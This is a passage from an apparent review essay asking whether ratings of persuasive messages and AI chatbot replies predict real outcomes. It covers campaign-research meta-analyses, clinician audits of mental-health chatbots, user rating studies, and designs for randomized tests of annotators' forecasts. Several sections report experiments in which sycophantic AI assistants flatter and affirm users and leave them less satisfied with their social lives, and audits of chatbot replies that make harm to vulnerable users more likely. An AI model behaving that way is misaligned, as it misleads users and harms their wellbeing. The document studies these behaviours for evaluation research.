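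An earlier meta-analysis had seemed much more favourable to ratings. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and people's attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. They concluded that ratings are valuable for developing campaigns. Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*, call the 0.41 and the 58% mixed findings, and suggest that this may be partly because researchers define and measure perceived effectiveness differently. O'Keefe's simpler explanation is that the correlation compares people while the percentage compares messages.

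### Two messages and four readers

Suppose a university tests two leaflets that urge students to tell their parents about failed exams. Two students read leaflet A and two others read leaflet B. Each student rates how persuasive her leaflet is from 1 to 7. A week later, she rates how willing she is to tell her parents on the same scale. The numbers are invented.

| Reader | Leaflet | Rating | Willingness a week later |
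|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | B | 6 | 7 |

Across the four readers, ratings and willingness have a correlation of 0.88. Leaflet A has the higher average rating (5 against 4), but leaflet B's readers are more willing on average (5 against 4), so a university that chose by rating would print the worse leaflet. Readers 2 and 4 may have been nearly ready to tell their parents before they read anything, which would explain why each approved of a leaflet that matched her view and was willing a week later.

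The correlation among readers of leaflet A can't show whether A's average score is high or low, however many readers there are, because a correlation stays the same when everyone's score rises by the same amount. To learn whether ratings rank messages correctly, researchers have to correlate the messages' average ratings with their average effects. O'Keefe did this for 35 studies and found a mean correlation of −0.05. In a 2018 review, O'Keefe had treated a strong correlation among readers as a sign that ratings would rank messages well, but later rejected that reasoning.

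When two messages differ by the typical amount, a rating that reflects only the message could reach at most about 0.10, so most of the 0.41 has to come from differences between readers.

O'Keefe suggests that ratings partly measure how ready a person is to change. A smoker who has already set a date to quit finds an anti-smoking advert convincing, while a committed smoker finds it stupid. The smoker with a quit date is also more likely to quit, even if the advert has no effect on either of them. Consistent with this, people who had recently taken an HIV test rated messages urging testing more highly than people who had never taken one did.

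*Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs* reports a trial with the same pattern. Of 569 young adults, 295 saw eight messages about vaping and the rest saw messages about sun safety. The vaping messages had no detectable effect on beliefs, perceived harms or behaviour. But people who rated the vaping messages as more effective were less likely, a month later, to intend to try cigarettes. This link comes from an exploratory analysis, so it may be a coincidence. If it is real, the participants' readiness to change would be a more likely explanation than the messages, since the messages had no measurable effect.

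There is also evidence that finding a message persuasive helps it to persuade. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* tested both directions in data about messages that use fear, and the data favoured perceived effectiveness as the cause. Two of its data sets, with 202 and 204 people, measured everything at one time, which makes it hard to rule out readiness as a cause of both perceived effectiveness and persuasion. Even if perceived effectiveness does help to persuade each reader, that wouldn't show which of two messages will change more minds.

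### Asking about effects instead of quality

In one of several replies to O'Keefe's review in 2018, Joseph Cappella defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. They are cheaper than experiments when a campaign has 100 adverts to choose from. In one study by Cappella and two colleagues, each person saw four of 100 anti-smoking adverts and then reported their intention to quit. O'Keefe objects that such a study can't validate ratings as a way of choosing adverts, because nobody can tell which of the four affected the person's intention.

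Seth Noar and colleagues replied that studies of ratings vary widely in their questions and designs. Some questions are about the message and others are about its effect on the reader, and the difference may matter. *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions* (Baig, Noar and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest comparison of the two. For three weeks, smokers carried cigarette packs that the researchers had labelled with short messages. At the last visit, 703 of them said whether they agreed with statements about the message, such as "This message is powerful", and with statements about themselves, such as "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke".

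Smokers who gave the message high scores usually also gave its effect high scores (correlation 0.82). When the researchers separated the two statistically, high scores for the message were associated with paying attention to the label, while high scores for its effect were associated with thinking about the harms of smoking, stubbing out cigarettes early and trying to quit. Baig and colleagues explain this partly by the principle of compatibility, which holds that a question predicts a behaviour better when it asks about that specific behaviour.

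Their study still compares smokers rather than messages, and the smokers reported their ratings and their behaviour at the same visit. The control group received messages about litter, such as a reminder that cigarette butts don't biodegrade. The results were similar in both groups, although some links were no longer significant in the smaller samples. This makes readiness to change a plausible explanation, since a smoker who says that a label about litter discourages her from smoking may mostly be saying so because she already wants to stop.

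Jongenelis and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by measuring behaviour later and controlling for earlier behaviour. They showed 3,001 Australian drinkers one of three pieces of advice: count your drinks, set a limit, or refuse a drink you don't want. Three weeks later, 1,749 of them reported how often they had followed the advice. The table shows how well each statement predicted this, measured as the change in later behaviour (in standard deviations) associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the rating.

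| The message… | Link with behaviour three weeks later |
|---|---|
| motivates me to reduce the amount of alcohol I drink | 0.20 |
| makes me stop and think about my drinking | 0.16 |
| makes me feel concerned about my drinking | 0.13 |
| is personally relevant | 0.10 |
| is believable | 0.08 |
| is easy to understand | 0.03 |

The last figure could be chance. Clarity is probably the easiest of these qualities for an outsider to judge, but it was the least useful for predicting what the drinkers did. Even the statement that predicted this best was a weak predictor compared with their behavior before they saw the message, which had a link of about 0.5. Someone who had recently decided to cut down could also have agreed with the statement about motivation even if the message had not influenced them.

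A trial of anti-vaping adverts is more informative because it was randomized. In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either adverts from the Real Cost campaign or control videos. They watched three videos at each of three visits and completed a final survey at a fourth, over three weeks. By the end, those who had seen the adverts were less susceptible to vaping than the control group. At the first visit, they had also rated their videos higher, both as messages and for how the videos affected them.

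Ma and colleagues then estimated how much of the adverts' benefit passed through each kind of rating. The path through perceived effects accounted for the whole benefit, with a standardized size of −0.30 (negative because susceptibility fell), while the path through opinions of the message was much smaller, at −0.04. This is good evidence for asking about effects, but the researchers randomized the videos and not the ratings, so something else that the adverts changed could have caused both the ratings and the lower susceptibility.

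The ratings here were higher for the more effective set of videos. But this is a single comparison, between anti-vaping adverts and control videos, which is probably easier than choosing between two anti-vaping adverts. A campaign needs ratings to help it choose between rival messages, and O'Keefe's 58% comes from comparisons of that kind.

A campaign can also measure attitudes directly, without waiting for behaviour or asking anyone to rate a message. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* examined 317 studies of 22 kinds of variation between messages. The advantage of one version over another was very similar whether the researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. One person's stated intention can still be a poor guide to what that person will do, even if messages that raise average intentions also tend to change average behaviour. In the study of homeless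 adolescents, for example, statements of commitment did not predict abstinence.

### From campaign messages to AI replies

Evaluations of AI persuasion have sometimes used ratings of how persuasive a message seems instead of measuring its actual effect. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes studies in which people rated arguments by OpenAI's GPT-3 as no less persuasive than human-written ones, or rated passages as more persuasive after a model had rewritten them. None of these studies measured whether anyone changed their mind. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that OpenAI classified its o1 model as a medium risk for political persuasion mainly because of such ratings. Anthropic instead measured opinion change by asking people for their opinion before and after they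 read an argument, though Chen and colleagues criticize other parts of that design.

The evidence about wording suggests that "Which reply is better?" is a poor question for predicting what a reply will lead to. Annotators can answer it by judging clarity or warmth, much as the drinkers could agree that advice was easy to understand without intending to follow it. A rating form could instead ask which reply would make the student who failed her exams more likely to tell her parents.

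However, better wording may not make the annotator's forecast much more accurate. The smokers, drinkers and adolescents reported effects on themselves, but an annotator can't truthfully say that a reply "makes me want to tell my parents". Broockman's practitioners are closer to annotators because they predicted effects on other people, and they did barely better than chance even with a clearly worded question about each message's effect. Stafford suspects that people struggle to set aside their own reaction to an advert when judging how it will affect people unlike them. An annotator who would welcome the soothing reply could make the same mistake about the student.

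The student could say how a reply affects her, but her answer alone wouldn't show which reply is better. If she is already close to telling her parents, she may say that either reply makes her want to. As with the leaflets, a developer would have to give many students one of the two replies at random and compare the average results.

Almost all of this evidence is about single messages that every reader saw in the same form, and most of the readers never replied. An annotator can read what the student wrote, which could make it easier to see what she needs. But the annotator also has to predict the rest of the conversation, which the people who rated campaign messages did not have to do.

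Chen and colleagues tested whole conversations. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, to watch a video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, or to watch an unrelated video. On a five-point scale of support for immigrants' access to benefits, the chatbot raised the average by 0.36 points compared with the unrelated video, and 0.21 points of that remained five weeks later. The teacher's video had about the same effect. The chatbot typically sent five messages, each partly a response to what the person had written. The experiment measured the chatbot's overall effect, so it doesn't show which message changed anyone's mind, or whether an annotator reading the messages one at a time could have identified it.

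## Whether ratings of AI replies match what later happens to users

Studies of therapy sessions and campaign messages give only indirect evidence about the AI replies that annotators rate. Researchers have also collected many ratings of AI replies, and several experiments have followed AI users for weeks. A study needs both ratings and outcomes for the same replies to show whether ratings predict outcomes, but most studies have only one of the two.

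### Clinicians' ratings of chatbots

A bad reply could do serious harm in a conversation about mental health, so developers and researchers often ask clinicians to judge replies in these conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit called SIM-VAIL. A language model instructed to provoke unsafe replies played vulnerable users, each with one of five psychological problems and one of six aims, such as someone with mania who wants help with a risky plan. It held 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges with nine chatbots. AI judges then scored each exchange and each whole conversation for risk, from 1 to 10.

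The researchers checked the scores for single exchanges by having 27 doctors rate 375 of the exchanges, which produced 488 ratings. For each rating, the doctor saw only one user message and the reply to it, and judged how safe or harmful the reply was for the user's mental health. After the researchers adjusted for each doctor's general leniency or severity, two doctors' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41. A doctor's rating and the AI judge's correlated at 0.49.

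Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated ratings are at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement. That conclusion is fair, but the standard is low. Under classical test theory, a reliability of 0.41 means that one doctor's rating can't correlate above 0.64 with anything, including the user's health a month later. The AI judge agrees with doctors slightly better than they agree with one another, perhaps only because its ratings, like a reward model's, contain less random variation. The doctors were also not chosen for expertise in psychiatry. Of the ten who gave a specialty, six were general practitioners, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist.

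The audit also found a correlation of 0.87 between the average score of a conversation's exchanges and the score for the whole conversation. AI judges gave both scores using the same criteria, and the whole conversation consists of the exchanges that went into the average. A high correlation would therefore be expected, and it doesn't show that ratings of single replies predict how a conversation goes or what happens to the user afterwards.

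The audit gives some reason to doubt that an early reply would predict later ones well. The researchers sorted the conversations into four groups, in which risk stayed low, rose gradually, jumped after the first exchange and stayed high, or rose and then fell. A harmless first reply could therefore begin a conversation that slowly became dangerous, and an alarming reply could come just before the risk fell.

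In the audit's most informative test, the researchers took about 500 conversations, found the first reply in each with a risk score of at least 7, and had a model rewrite it more safely. They then let the simulated conversation continue from both versions. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower after the safer version, and the difference did not fade significantly. This comes close to measuring the difference in *Q* between two replies to the same history, and it suggests that one reply can change what follows. But the chatbot may just have continued in the style of its last message. The user was also a language model, and the outcome was another AI rating of the chatbot, so the test can't show whether the safer reply would have helped a person.

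Psychiatrists don't necessarily agree with one another more than other doctors do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about problems such as self-harm, delusions and eating disorders. The psychiatrists used the same instructions to score eight aspects of safety and quality. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each explained a consistent approach. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the user engaged, and one paid particular attention to culture.

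Some of this disagreement wouldn't matter to a developer comparing two replies. The psychiatrists differed in severity by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, but a severe rater can still rank replies in the same order as a lenient one. A difference in approach, however, can reverse the order. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might prefer a reply that sends a suicidal user straight to a crisis line, while one who values engagement might expect that user to leave. Following real users could show how many leave, but it couldn't settle how much risk is worth taking to keep someone talking.

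OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a larger project in which psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to messages about serious mental health problems. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. How much better than chance that is depends on the share of replies they approved. If they approved half, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74%, the middle of the reported range, would be about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If they approved 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 74% would be less than a fifth of the way to perfect agreement.

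The clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimates that its update cut the number of replies that broke its guidelines by 65–80%. The guidelines depend on predictions, such as that distressed users will be better off if the model encourages them to turn to friends, family or professionals. None of the published figures shows whether users who received the new replies contacted anyone or were safer afterwards.

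Some researchers ask a judge to predict directly whether a reply will lead to harm. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, and generated 2,160 scenarios with similar dangers. An AI judge then labelled about 140,000 replies from four chatbots as making further harm more likely, less likely or neither. It judged that 37% made harm more likely. The judge knew the scenario but did not see the earlier conversation.

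These labels are forecast ratings in the strict sense, but the simulation couldn't show whether they were right. The researchers wrote the users' messages in advance, following clinical models of how each condition gets worse, so the simulated users deteriorated regardless of what the chatbots replied. None of the other projects followed real users either, so their researchers could only check ratings against other ratings.

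### Users' ratings and their second thoughts

Users can at least report how a conversation went for them. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a data set for which 109 employees of a technology company used one of four AI assistants for about four weeks, for their own tasks and problems. After each of 695 conversations, they rated the empathy of each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 5, then rated the assistant as a whole.

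When users marked at least one reply as poor, their overall ratings were 0.66 points lower on average, after adjusting for the type of assistant and user characteristics. The unadjusted difference was large, at 1.14 standard deviations. Users who gave high overall ratings also tended to report that the task had succeeded and that they would use the assistant again.

The study can't establish that one bad reply spoils a conversation, though it may well do so. Users rated the replies after the conversation, so a disappointing end could have lowered their opinion of an earlier reply. The same person gave both ratings within minutes, so a bad mood could have lowered both. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer, averaging 11.7 turns compared with 9.5, perhaps because users had to keep trying to get what they wanted.

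A smaller result from the same project is more directly relevant to annotators. The researchers had GPT-4o read 672 of the conversations and estimate, on a five-level scale, how empathetic each user had found the assistant. Its estimate matched the user's own rating 48.7% of the time. Users' ratings were "very good" in 314 conversations, so answering "very good" every time would have been right 46.7% of the time. GPT-4o's estimates were still somewhat correlated with users' ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.37.

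A newer model might do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But the users' comments suggest that the text didn't show everything they wanted. One user, worried about several projects at once, found the assistant's list of seven suggestions overwhelming. The assistant apologized and offered three simpler ones. The user rated this reply as poor and called its empathy superficial, though an outsider might have considered it a good recovery.

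*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* describes a study that recorded whether users later changed their ratings of AI conversations. Eight people installed a browser extension called BITE for two weeks. It prompted them to rate a conversation soon afterward, and again if they later opened an email that resembled the conversation, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. The extension recorded 182 conversations and collected both ratings for 71 of them, 44 hours apart on average. The table shows how many ratings changed.

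| Rating of the AI's answer | Lowered | Raised | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 36 | 18 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 32 | 8 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 3 | above 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 0 | 15 | 0.083 |

Most of the changes were for the worse, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. The evidence is even weaker than the number of conversations suggests. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were decreases, which would give a *p*-value far below 0.001 if they were independent. The reported value is 0.068, which is the result the researchers' test gives if it compares people rather than conversations and only four people changed their ratings, all in the same direction. A few participants who each revised many ratings could therefore account for most of the changes in the table. With five independent tests, there is also a 23% chance that at least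 one will look significant by luck.

Other features of the study could have pushed ratings down. A rating near the top of a five-point scale has more room to fall than to rise, and the second prompt directly asked people whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Homework accounted for 69% of the recorded conversations, so the study provides little evidence about emotional support. The researchers treat the results as exploratory and warn that a matching email doesn't prove that the user acted on the AI's answer.

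The study is more useful for its examples of why people change their minds. One participant relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and repeated it to colleagues with complete confidence, until a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. An annotator who didn't know the policy would have missed the error too. A second rating can be better informed than the first, but it is still an opinion and may not show what the user gained or lost.

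### What users liked and what followed

Two longer experiments measured more than what people thought of the AI. In the first, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of three AI systems or to no AI. A sycophantic system affirmed people's views, a neutral one offered several perspectives, and a challenging one argued back. People with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits.

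After their sessions, people with the sycophantic AI reported feeling better and more understood than people with the neutral one. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more willing to act on the advice. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real-life social contact, rating it 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. By Rosenthal's conversion, this difference is equivalent to 45% of the sycophantic group being satisfied and 55% of the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt about equally understood by them. Being affirmed also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong.

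In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three systems, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because it seemed to understand them best and was easiest to talk to.

A developer would therefore rank the sycophantic system above the neutral one by users' reactions after each session, but below it by users' satisfaction with their social lives. This reversal is a good reason not to assume that immediate approval predicts later outcomes, but it depends on a small difference in one self-reported measure, which the researchers had registered as exploratory. The experiment also compared whole policies, so it doesn't show which affirming replies caused harm or whether a single one would.

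*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day experiment carried out with OpenAI. Participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 of them met the conditions for the analysis. Before and after the experiment, they answered separately whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human to discuss personal issues, so they could choose both. The share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

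Everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT, so something else could have caused these overall changes. But the researchers assigned conversation topics at random, and the changes differed by topic.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Not personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

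The personal conversations are the most likely reason for the difference, although the groups already differed slightly on the first day. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and uneven losses between the groups may have contributed to that initial difference. Shi and colleagues still found a clear effect after adjusting for people's starting preferences.

They also used AI classifiers to measure how often ChatGPT's messages did things such as express empathy or validate the user's feelings, and compared these measurements with what users preferred at the end. Users who received one standard deviation more validation had nearly twice the odds of choosing an AI at the end. Users who received more expressions of empathy were less likely to choose a human.

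This is one of the few results that link labels on AI replies to something measured in real users weeks later. But each label summarizes a month of messages, and confounding is as likely here as in the logs of counsellors' conversations, because users who share more problems get more empathy in return. The researchers measured 13 behaviours across users and ChatGPT, and 12 of them predicted both preferences, as we would expect if nearly all of them reflected how personal the conversations were. Also, preferring an AI is not in itself a harm.

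In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people describe an emotional experience for five minutes to either an AI or a stranger. Participants said which they would prefer before being randomly assigned to one, and the analysis covered 944 of them. The AI got clearly better ratings than the strangers only from people who had wanted to talk to an AI. Yet an AI judge found the AI's messages just as empathetic when the user had wanted a human. The difference in ratings seems to have come from the users' expectations, which an annotator couldn't have seen from the replies.

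People who forecast the effects of AI conversations can also be wrong about the direction of the effect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, described an experiment to 249 researchers, and 82.3% predicted that talking to a sycophantic AI would push people further towards the choice they already favoured. In the experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money or forecasting a share price. For each decision, they were randomly assigned to talk to an AI first or not.

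The AI flattered people and gave 63% more arguments for their first inclination than against it. But the conversations moved people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann think this happened because the AI also gave people useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, people's accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

The experts predicted a system's average effect without reading individual replies, so this was not a test of annotation. But an annotator could make the same mistake by noticing a real fault in a reply and overestimating its harm. Sycophancy did matter, since the conversations brought people's choices together less when the researchers told the AI to be even more sycophantic. Users also found that version less useful and less enjoyable, whereas the people in Ibrahim's study preferred the sycophantic AI. The researchers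 suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. People may also want more affirmation when they discuss a relationship than when they forecast a share price.

The experiment also used AI ratings of first replies to measure how strongly the AI supported users' initial inclinations in each kind of task. In tasks where the first replies were more supportive, the conversations did less to bring people's choices together. So a rating of a single reply carried some information about a measured decision. But the comparison is between 30 kinds of decision, and some kinds may both invite supportive replies and leave people harder to sway. The rating would then predict the effect without the reply causing it. The result also doesn't show that ratings could pick the better of two replies to the same person.

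### Good answers that don't reach the user

Developers often test a model without a user and treat the score as a sign of how well it will serve people. Bean and colleagues examined this for medical advice in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Three language models from 2024 named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the same descriptions directly. People who used those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used their usual sources.

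Neither the models' scores on standard medical questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. Some people left out important details when they described the problem, and others didn't adopt a correct suggestion. A doctor would have had good reason to rate the models' direct answers highly, but those ratings would have poorly predicted what people understood.

Chang, Anderson and Hofman found a similar mismatch in *ChatBench* (2025). Using 396 questions from a widely used test, they compared two models' accuracy alone with people's accuracy after talking to the models. The models' accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used the models. These questions have correct answers, so differences in taste can't explain the mismatch, as they could for a preference between two comforting messages.

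In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared how a model did when tested alone with how much users approved of it and how their work turned out. They created several personas by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. An "objective" persona was told to put accuracy before agreement, a strongly sycophantic one was told to put agreement first, and a baseline had no special instructions. When a simulated user argued for a wrong answer to questions that invite common misconceptions, the objective persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%.

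Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the personas, and 198 others used one for feedback on emails they had written. Users rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it was the most accurate under pressure. The personas didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails, so neither accuracy nor user ratings matched a detectable difference in these outcomes.

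The accuracy test could still be useful. Writing a complaint about the wrong headphones hardly depends on whether an assistant can resist a false claim, so the test may have measured a strength that the task didn't need. The objective persona might be more useful in a conversation where the user is about to act on a mistake. With only about 50 people per persona, the study would also miss a difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time. Another AI model graded the emails, so the measure of success was itself a rating.

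### The comparison that is missing

The table sets out what each study of real or simulated users had someone rate, and what the researchers measured afterwards.

| Study | Who rated what | Later measure | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Doctors and AI judges rated single exchanges | AI scores of the chatbot's next replies to simulated users | Up to five exchanges later |
| SENSE-7 | Users rated each reply after the conversation | Users' overall rating | Minutes later |
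| *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* | Users rated conversations | The same users' revised ratings | About 44 hours later |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Users rated each session | Satisfaction with social contact | Over three weeks |
| Shi and colleagues | AI classifiers labelled messages | Preferred partner for personal issues | After 28 days |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | AI rated first replies | Decisions | Same session |
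| Naveed and Fain | Users rated the assistant | Opinions and quality of emails | Same session |

None of the studies in the table tests an annotator's forecast, because each has the wrong kind of rating or the wrong kind of later measure. The doctors were outsiders who judged single replies, but there were no real users to follow. Ibrahim's participants reported on their real social lives, but they rated sessions they had taken part in. Shi's classifiers and Conlon and Schwardmann's AI ratings come closest, since they connect labels on replies with what real users later preferred or decided, but in neither case did a person read one reply and predict its effect.

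The shoppers in the RLHS experiment rated a service they had used themselves, and the testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update were judging a whole system, so neither case shows whether annotators can predict the effects of a single AI reply. No published study appears to have asked annotators for such predictions and then compared them with measured outcomes for the users who received the replies.

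Annotators might still pass such a test. Their forecasts might be accurate when the harm is visible in the text, as when a chatbot encourages someone's delusion, but poor when it depends on what the user does next. Until somebody checks, a developer can use clinicians' ratings as evidence that clinicians find a model's replies acceptable, but not that users are better off.

One reason for the gap is that many of the replies people rate never reach a user. Another is that an assistant's later replies also affect the outcome, and these may change over time. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analysed conversations between GPT-4.1 and 110 people who talked to it weekly for four weeks. Over that time, the model asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions, and when the distress came from within, it more often set boundaries or referred them elsewhere. An annotator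 who rated a question from the first week and expected the model to keep asking as many would have been wrong.

Outcomes are also hard to collect, but Shi's experiment did so by surveying people twice, 28 days apart, and it also had the text of their conversations with ChatGPT. Annotators could have been asked to read some of the replies, without seeing the second survey, and predict who would turn away from human company. Even that test would not have separated the effect of the replies from differences between the people who received them.

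## How to test and use such ratings in alignment evaluation

A developer could test annotators' forecasts with much the same tools it uses for A/B tests. It would pause a real conversation just before the assistant answers, prepare two replies, and send one at random. The conversation would then continue, and the developer would measure the outcome later. Annotators would read the history and both replies, without knowing which one the user received, and forecast the outcome of each. If users do better after the replies that annotators favoured, the forecasts have some validity.

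The user can't wait for annotators to make their forecasts, so the developer would save both replies and collect the forecasts later, before any outcomes arrive. If the outcome is whether the student who failed her exams tells her parents within a week, annotators have several days.

Fresh and Shin relate this design to medical trials that randomise patients again at later stages of treatment. The results apply only to the kinds of conversation history tested, so the developer needs histories that resemble the assistant's real use, or separate results for different kinds.

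### What to measure and what to beat

The developer should name the outcome before the test begins, so that nobody can pick the most flattering measure afterwards. It is easy to check whether the student tells her parents, but a frightening reply could also make her tell them, so the test should also measure how she is doing. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue for using questionnaires that psychologists have validated, such as ones for loneliness or well-being. They warn that a model's guess at someone's state of mind from their messages is at best a weak substitute unless researchers validate it too.

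Mitchell and colleagues also argue for measuring the horizon in calendar time. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring the subject, while one who mentions them in ten weekly sessions may be in trouble, even if both write the same number of words.

The longer a study follows participants, the more of them drop out. If the hard question drives away more students than the soothing reply does, comparing only those who answer the final survey would no longer be a randomised comparison. The developer should include everyone it randomised in the analysis and show how the result changes under different assumptions about the missing students.

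Short-term results are sometimes good enough. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied randomised experiments on changes to a deployed AI assistant that measured how much people used it. In 286 comparisons, the three-day and seven-day results fell into the same category (better, worse or unclear) 87.8% of the time. But this is evidence about use, and the student might use an assistant more because it soothes her every night.

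The same version of the assistant should continue the conversation after either reply, and the developer should report which version it was. The forecasters should be the annotators whose ratings the developer relies on, and they should see only what they normally see when rating.

Human ratings also have to predict better than simple automatic methods, not just better than chance. A rule that always picks the longer reply is free, and a statistical model or an AI judge is inexpensive. In the 286 comparisons, random guesses scored 41.0 out of 100 on F1, which here falls with both wrong and missed predictions. Always predicting the more common direction scored 56.2, although this rule used the results to determine which direction was more common. Li and colleagues' own method scored 82.9. Annotators who scored 56 would beat random guessing by 15 points but do no better than a rule that ignores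 the text.

Pairs where annotators and the AI judge prefer the same reply can't show which of them better predicts how the conversation turns out. A developer that wants to know whether annotators are worth their pay should therefore include many pairs on which the annotators and the judge disagree.

### How many conversations it takes

Suppose 45% of conversations end well after one reply and 55% after the other. The usual formula for the number of conversations needed per reply is

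*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Here *n* is about 390, or 780 conversations for the pair. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

| Success rates | Conversations per reply |
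|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 95 |
| 45% and 55% | 390 |
| 47.5% and 52.5% | 1,570 |
| 49% and 51% | 9,800 |

Running 780 conversations shows only which of two replies is better, so it tests the annotators' judgment just once. Testing them on 100 pairs would take 78,000 conversations. Even then, if they were right about 60 of the pairs, the margin of error would put their accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

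Pooling requires fewer conversations. The developer can use each history just once, with one user, and randomly assign that user either the reply annotators favoured or the other one. It then compares all the favoured replies with all the others. If the replies in each pair differ by 10 points and annotators pick the better one 60% of the time, the favoured replies will do better by 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. Detecting this takes about 19,600 conversations in total, a quarter as many as before. If annotators are right 70% of the time, the advantage is 4 points and 4,900 conversations are enough. The pooled test measures what the developer gains by following its annotators, but not which reply was better in any given pair.

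The developer can also use fewer conversations by concentrating on pivotal moments. Li and colleagues had an AI judge read logged conversations and pick the turns where the next reply could most change the user's progress. When they used 100 of these turns as test cases, their scores predicted the experiments much better than when they used 100 random turns (an F1 of 66.3 against 32.4). With 1,000 cases, the advantage was only 2.9 points. The judge had read how each conversation continued, so it may have favoured turns that look important only in hindsight.

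Comparing whole models can take even less data, since two models may differ by more than two replies do. But each experiment gives only one difference in ratings and one difference in outcomes. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, therefore recommends collecting these pairs from many similar past changes and checking whether the difference in ratings predicts the difference in outcomes.

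Measurement error can make a relationship in such a collection look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's worked example, differences in the evaluation score explain 60% of the variance in the differences in outcome, but a simple analysis would find only 24% because both are measured with error. Researchers who know the size of the errors can correct for them.

### Why a rating can work for models and fail for replies

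Averaging over many replies can turn poor individual judgments into a reliable ranking of models. Suppose model A gives a better reply than model B to 60% of prompts, and annotators recognise the better reply 60% of the time. They will prefer A's reply in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of comparisons. Over 5,000 prompts, A is almost certain to win more comparisons than B.

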